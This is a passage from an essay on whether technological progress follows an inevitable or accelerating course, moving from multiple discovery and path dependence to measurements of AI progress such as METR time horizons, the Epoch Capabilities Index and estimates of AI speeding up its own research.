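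Later researchers found that such cases are common. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, reviews their work in *Progression of the Inevitable* (2009). In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62 per cent believed that someone else had anticipated their work at least once. In a study of American patent disputes, 70 per cent involved two sides who could both prove that they had a working model within a year of each other. The second figure is weak evidence about inventions in general, because a dispute arises only when two people claim the same thing.

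The psychologist Dean Simonton counted how many people had made each of 1,546 discoveries and found that the numbers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare, independent chance events produce. Kelly takes this as a sign that individual inventors are replaceable. But a Poisson distribution also includes discoveries nobody makes. The historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people each reaching for one of a thousand apples. On average, two or more people choose the same apple in about 264 cases, and nobody chooses the other 368 apples left untouched. If discovery works like this, simultaneous discoveries are common even though more than a third of the available discoveries are missed at first.

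Shared knowledge explains most of these coincidences without a developmental law. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace had both read Thomas Malthus on population before they thought of natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton, in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, says that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the problem. His claim is conditional, so it doesn't imply that any society had to acquire the knowledge and tools.

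Even inventors who work in secret aren't fully independent. Kelly describes six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States that separately worked out the same formula for a nuclear chain reaction around the time of the Second World War. He calls this strong evidence of inevitability. But all six teams were working on the same problem with the same physics, starting from the discovery of nuclear fission, which two German chemists had published in January 1939.

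The timing of inventions also favours shared knowledge as the explanation for simultaneous invention. Bell and Gray, who worked from the same body of knowledge, filed their telephone papers within hours of each other, while writing appeared in Mexico about 3,000 years after it did in Southwest Asia. If technology developed on its own timetable, even societies that had no contact should make the same inventions at about the same time.

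### Kelly's case for inevitable inventions

Kelly accepts that inventions need preconditions, but argues that these also arrive in a predictable order. His example is the light bulb. At least 23 people made incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, so if Edison had never lived, someone else would have sold one. Kelly considers the general idea of the bulb inevitable, but not Edison's filament of carbonised bamboo.

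This is convincing for a society that already has electricity, glassblowing and vacuum pumps. But whether the prediction holds depends on how loosely we describe the invention, as with Smart's 95/5 rule. The Inca quipu confirms a prediction of "a system for recording information", but most scholars would say that the Inca refute a prediction of "writing".

To show that whole sequences repeat, Kelly used a list of 53 prehistoric inventions that the archaeologist John Troeng believed had arisen separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and East Asia with Australia. Kelly calculated a correlation of 0.93 between the orders in which they appeared in the three regions. For the 22 inventions that people in the Americas also made, the correlation across all four regions was 0.85.

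Kelly's figures could come from a very rough common order, much of which prerequisites would explain. If inventions fell into three equally large eras, and every region went through the eras in the same order but made the inventions within each era in a random order, the rank correlation between two regions would still average about 0.89. With four eras, it would be about 0.94. The calculation for the Americas also leaves out the 31 inventions that didn't appear there, which are the clearest failures of the prediction.

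Kelly says that some pairs of inventions keep the same order without any obvious reason, such as metalwork always coming after pottery. Smelting did follow pottery in many places, perhaps because potters had already learned to control very hot fires. But other metalwork came before pottery around the Great Lakes of North America, where people hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before anyone there made pots.

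### Path dependence

The opposing view is that early accidents can have lasting effects. Economists call a process path dependent when each choice makes the same choice more attractive later, so an inferior option can win because it came first. The width of railway track is an example. George Stephenson took his gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches from the wagonways of English coal mines. Isambard Kingdom Brunel built the Great Western Railway with rails just over 7 feet apart, and in trials in 1845 his trains were faster. But Britain already had about seven times as much track in Stephenson's gauge, and in 1846 Parliament made it the standard for new lines. More than half of the world's railway track now uses it.

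Kelly could accept all of this, because he thinks railways were inevitable but not their dimensions. Path dependence counts against his view only if an accident can change the general course of technology, and the history of the horse suggests that it can. Horses evolved in North America but died out there roughly 10,000 years ago, possibly because people hunted them. If Turchin and colleagues are right about cavalry, this extinction removed one of the main causes of large states from the Americas. The Spanish brought horses back, and by the eighteenth century the Comanche had built a powerful mounted society on the southern plains.

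## AI progress since 2019 as a test under way

Researchers are measuring AI progress while it happens, whereas nobody can rerun the history of the Americas. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society mostly disagree about how technology has changed in the past and where that leads. The measurements can settle part of this dispute. The null model would already account for a constant exponential rate of improvement, and a single new method could explain a rate that rose once and then held steady. Only a rate that keeps rising would distinguish accelerating returns from these explanations.

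### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long skilled people take to do each task in a set, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. METR (2026) revised the measure in January, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks. The table shows how quickly the best models' horizons doubled.

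| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time gets shorter down each column, which could reflect either steady acceleration or a single speed-up around 2024. A single speed-up would produce this pattern because the periods overlap and each shorter one contains a larger share of fast years.

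The choice of tasks also affects the trend. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, so the trend became steeper even though the models were the same. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for errors in the human completion times changed the doubling times by less than 10 per cent, but that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks. Those people would have finished sooner, making long tasks look shorter than they are and hiding some of the recent growth.

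The best models are now close to the limit of what these tasks can measure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a horizon of 4.9 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released about ten weeks later, which is a doubling time of 57 days. At an 80 per cent success rate, their horizons rose from 49 to 70 minutes, a doubling time of about 140 days. The 95 per cent range for the 12-hour figure runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so the data hardly constrain the rate between two successive models.

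In November, METR published a new version with longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

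A continuing acceleration will take time to detect. Suppose the doubling time fell from seven months to four over two years. If it now stays at four months, horizons will grow eightfold in one year and 64-fold in two. If it keeps shrinking at the same percentage rate, they will grow 11-fold in one year and about 260-fold in two. With ranges as wide as the one for Opus 4.6, we probably couldn't tell 8 from 11, but we could tell 64 from 260 if METR had enough long tasks.

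If confirmed, an acceleration of this size would be much larger than the one in Kurzweil's formula for computing, in which the growth rate rises by 1.2 per cent a year. Applied to time horizons, the formula would have shortened a doubling time of 196 days in 2019 to about 180 days by 2026. The change that METR measured therefore needs a more specific explanation than his general law.

One forecast has already proved too slow. *Think Fast*, a study using data from 2019 to April 2026, estimated the length of tasks that models could do without writing out their reasoning. Its median prediction was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. Even the low end of that paper's full range of estimates,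 8 minutes, is ahead of the forecast. This counts against a constant exponential, but a single model could reflect a one-off jump, and Astra solved so many of the tasks that its score is hard to interpret.

### A steady rise on one scale can be acceleration on another

The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score had risen about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year. Its data up to September 2026 show a rise of about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress therefore seems to have sped up once rather than kept accelerating. A possible cause is that companies began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. That boost should fade once reinforcement learning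 takes up a large share of their computing, because that share can't keep growing.

But the size of an ECI point is arbitrary. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that five points have corresponded to about one doubling of the 80 per cent time horizon. A steady 15 points a year is therefore about three doublings a year, or one every four months, so the same progress is linear on Epoch's scale and exponential on METR's.

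Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define capability as e raised to the power of the ECI. On that scale, AI becomes more than three million times as capable every year. They chose the definition for convenience, and their conclusions don't depend on it, but it shows that a growth rate means little without a fixed unit. Taking the exponential a second time would turn the same steady rise in the ECI into double-exponential growth. Hardware prices have less of this problem because everyone can count calculations and dollars.

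Time horizons have a natural unit, but gaining a minute is harder at some points on the scale than at others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long each of METR's 228 tasks takes humans with how hard it was for 26 AI systems. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

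A model that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the easy stretch of the scale and then appear to slow down. METR estimates that GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in February 2025, so the best models crossed that stretch between those dates. Some of the speed-up since 2024 may therefore come from the scale rather than from faster improvement.

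### A test that exponential growth also passes

In *Jolting Technologies* (2025), David Orban proposes a formal test for acceleration. He defines "superexponential" growth as growth with a positive third derivative, which he calls a jolt. The first derivative of a quantity is its rate of change, the second is how fast that rate changes, and the third is how fast the second changes.

Orban's definition, which requires a positive third derivative, is too broad. If capability is C = exp(kt), the third derivative is k³·exp(kt), which is always positive, so ordinary exponential growth meets the definition. So does C = t³, although its doubling time keeps getting longer. A logistic curve also meets it until the curve reaches about 21 per cent of its ceiling. Orban uses this definition even though he acknowledges that it doesn't guarantee shrinking doubling times.

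His paper also defines a better candidate measure, which is C times its third derivative, divided by the product of its first and second derivatives. This equals exactly 1 for any exponential and 3 for a simple hyperbola, so a threshold of 1 instead of 0 would at least exclude the null model. A simpler method is to plot the logarithm of capability against time and check whether the line curves upwards.

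Orban tested his detector only on simulated data, because he lacked long enough records of real AI systems. With little noise, it found 95 per cent of the jolts and raised false alarms in 5 per cent of the other cases. With heavy noise, the figures were 85 and 15 per cent. If one technology in ten really had a jolt, the detector would find 8.5 jolts per hundred technologies under heavy noise and raise 13.5 false alarms, so most of its detections would be wrong. Real data would probably be harder still, since estimating a third derivative magnifies measurement errors.

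### How a curve produced a Tuesday in 2034

In early 2026, Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* fitted hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, partly as a joke. Each curve had the form k/(T − t) + c, where T is the date at which it becomes infinite. The measures were scores on a general knowledge test, the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written by an AI assistant, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI.

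When Pedersen searched for the single date that best fitted all five, the result was always the latest date the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant date is almost a straight line, and straight lines fitted most of the data better. An analyst who didn't notice this could have reported the search limit as a forecast.

He then fitted each series separately. Only the number of papers gave a best date that was not at the edge of the search range, a Tuesday in 2034. The date disappears without that series, but removing any of the others does not change it. When a reader found three mistakes in the test scores, correcting them left the date the same to the millisecond. As in the 1960 doomsday fit, the date was precise because of the equation, and that precision did not show it was reliable.

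Pedersen concludes that machines are improving steadily while human excitement accelerates. His claim about machines is too strong. He took logarithms of the amount of text per dollar, so a straight line in that series means exponential growth. Scores on the knowledge test can't exceed 100 per cent, so they have to level off even if the models continue to improve. The coding series has only two points, and a curve with two adjustable parameters can fit any two points perfectly.

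### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

An accelerating-returns model also needs a cause, in this case that better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this loop must be for the acceleration to be self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing stayed fixed. Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1.

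1. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient if they need less computing to reach the same capability. Both quantities have roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1.
2. The second is the proportional increase in research effort that each extra ECI point brings. Nobody has measured this well.
3. The third is how many ECI points companies gain when algorithms become 2.7 times (e times) as efficient. The estimate is 6.5.

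The second number must therefore be above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the real figure from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since early 2025, which works out at about 9 per cent more productivity per point. The engineers probably exaggerated, so the loop seems too weak for now, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

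This verdict could easily change. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. At that rate, if research effort still tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, and the same 9 per cent would be enough. It is also awkward for Kurzweil if research effort has to triple every year just to keep algorithms improving at a constant rate, because that would mean progress has depended on rapidly growing inputs.

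In this model, machines that can design better machines don't guarantee Good's intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI's ability to find them. An acceleration could also be temporary. If a piece of software already runs at half the maximum speed its hardware allows, AI can at most double its speed, and progress then depends on the parts of the work that AI doesn't improve. For the first year or two, a temporary acceleration would look the same as the start of a lasting one.

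### What METR found at Anthropic

The best direct evidence comes from METR's eleven-week review of Anthropic's internal data, which ended in late October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up.

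METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR considered the 80 per cent figure very uncertain and warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check.

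In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure: the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. If each ECI point raised research effort by 15 per cent, effort would double about every five points, or every four months at 15 points a year. The reported doubling is therefore roughly what we would expect near the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought, and making one person faster doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

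Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster too. He agreed that AI was speeding up research but said it was hard to say by how much.

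We also can't tell from the data whether the rate changed once or is still rising. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that public models alone could fit a single jump with the release of Claude Mythos. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, and points out that estimates of the speed-up have grown from at least 1.5 to 1.7 and then 1.9 as newer models were added. After a one-time change, we would expect the estimates to settle around one value. The rise is suggestive, but the range of 1.5 to 2.8 includes all three estimates.

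Naam offers two other explanations for the acceleration. One is that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was partly catching up. The other is that spending and other inputs grew faster, which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found could account for much of the acceleration. Epoch's index, which tracks the best model from any company, gives some support to the catching-up explanation, because it has risen at a fairly steady rate while Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed. But the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models, which the index leaves out.

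### Shorter horizons in real work

Naam argues mainly that tests exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Using data that Google and OpenAI published about their own staff's work, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his correction for unclear instructions and faulty tools. METR's time horizons, extrapolated from ECI scores, are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

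Such a gap doesn't by itself count against acceleration, because if real horizons were always a thirtieth of the measured ones, both would double at the same rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the trend in test results will be a poor guide to the feedback loop, which depends on how well AI does real research. But the evidence covers only four months at one company. Researchers may also give better models messier tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement.

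### Thorstad's objection and a reply

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such loop could run for long. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he notes that most accounts of an intelligence explosion need faster-than-exponential growth to last while intelligence increases by several orders of magnitude. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs equally strong evidence, and that a few years of fast growth can't provide it.

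Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. The productivity of chip research fell 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, but Moore's law continued because companies spent far more on that research. Thorstad expects AI research to face the same problem.

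This is a good objection to assuming that a self-improving system must accelerate, but it doesn't rule out acceleration. Progress will still speed up if better AI increases research effort faster than ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues include diminishing returns in their condition for acceleration, and the loop still meets that condition under some published estimates.

*Rebooting the Singularity*, a reply co-written by Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought, defends both strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. The weak version needs less extreme growth, and the paper argues that it is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. That may be right about safety, but a weaker hypothesis is also harder to refute. A single rise in the rate of progress could satisfy it without supporting the claim that progress keeps accelerating.

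The reply also includes a mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. By default, the model assumes that doubling effective computing power doubles the number of AI researchers. This may overstate the gain, because a thousand copies of one model could share the same blind spots and lack the range of ideas and training found among a thousand people. On the other hand, every copy is as good as the original, while a company that keeps hiring people eventually has to accept less able ones. Companies could find out which effect is larger by randomly varying how much AI labour and computing each research team receives, a version of an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues suggest.
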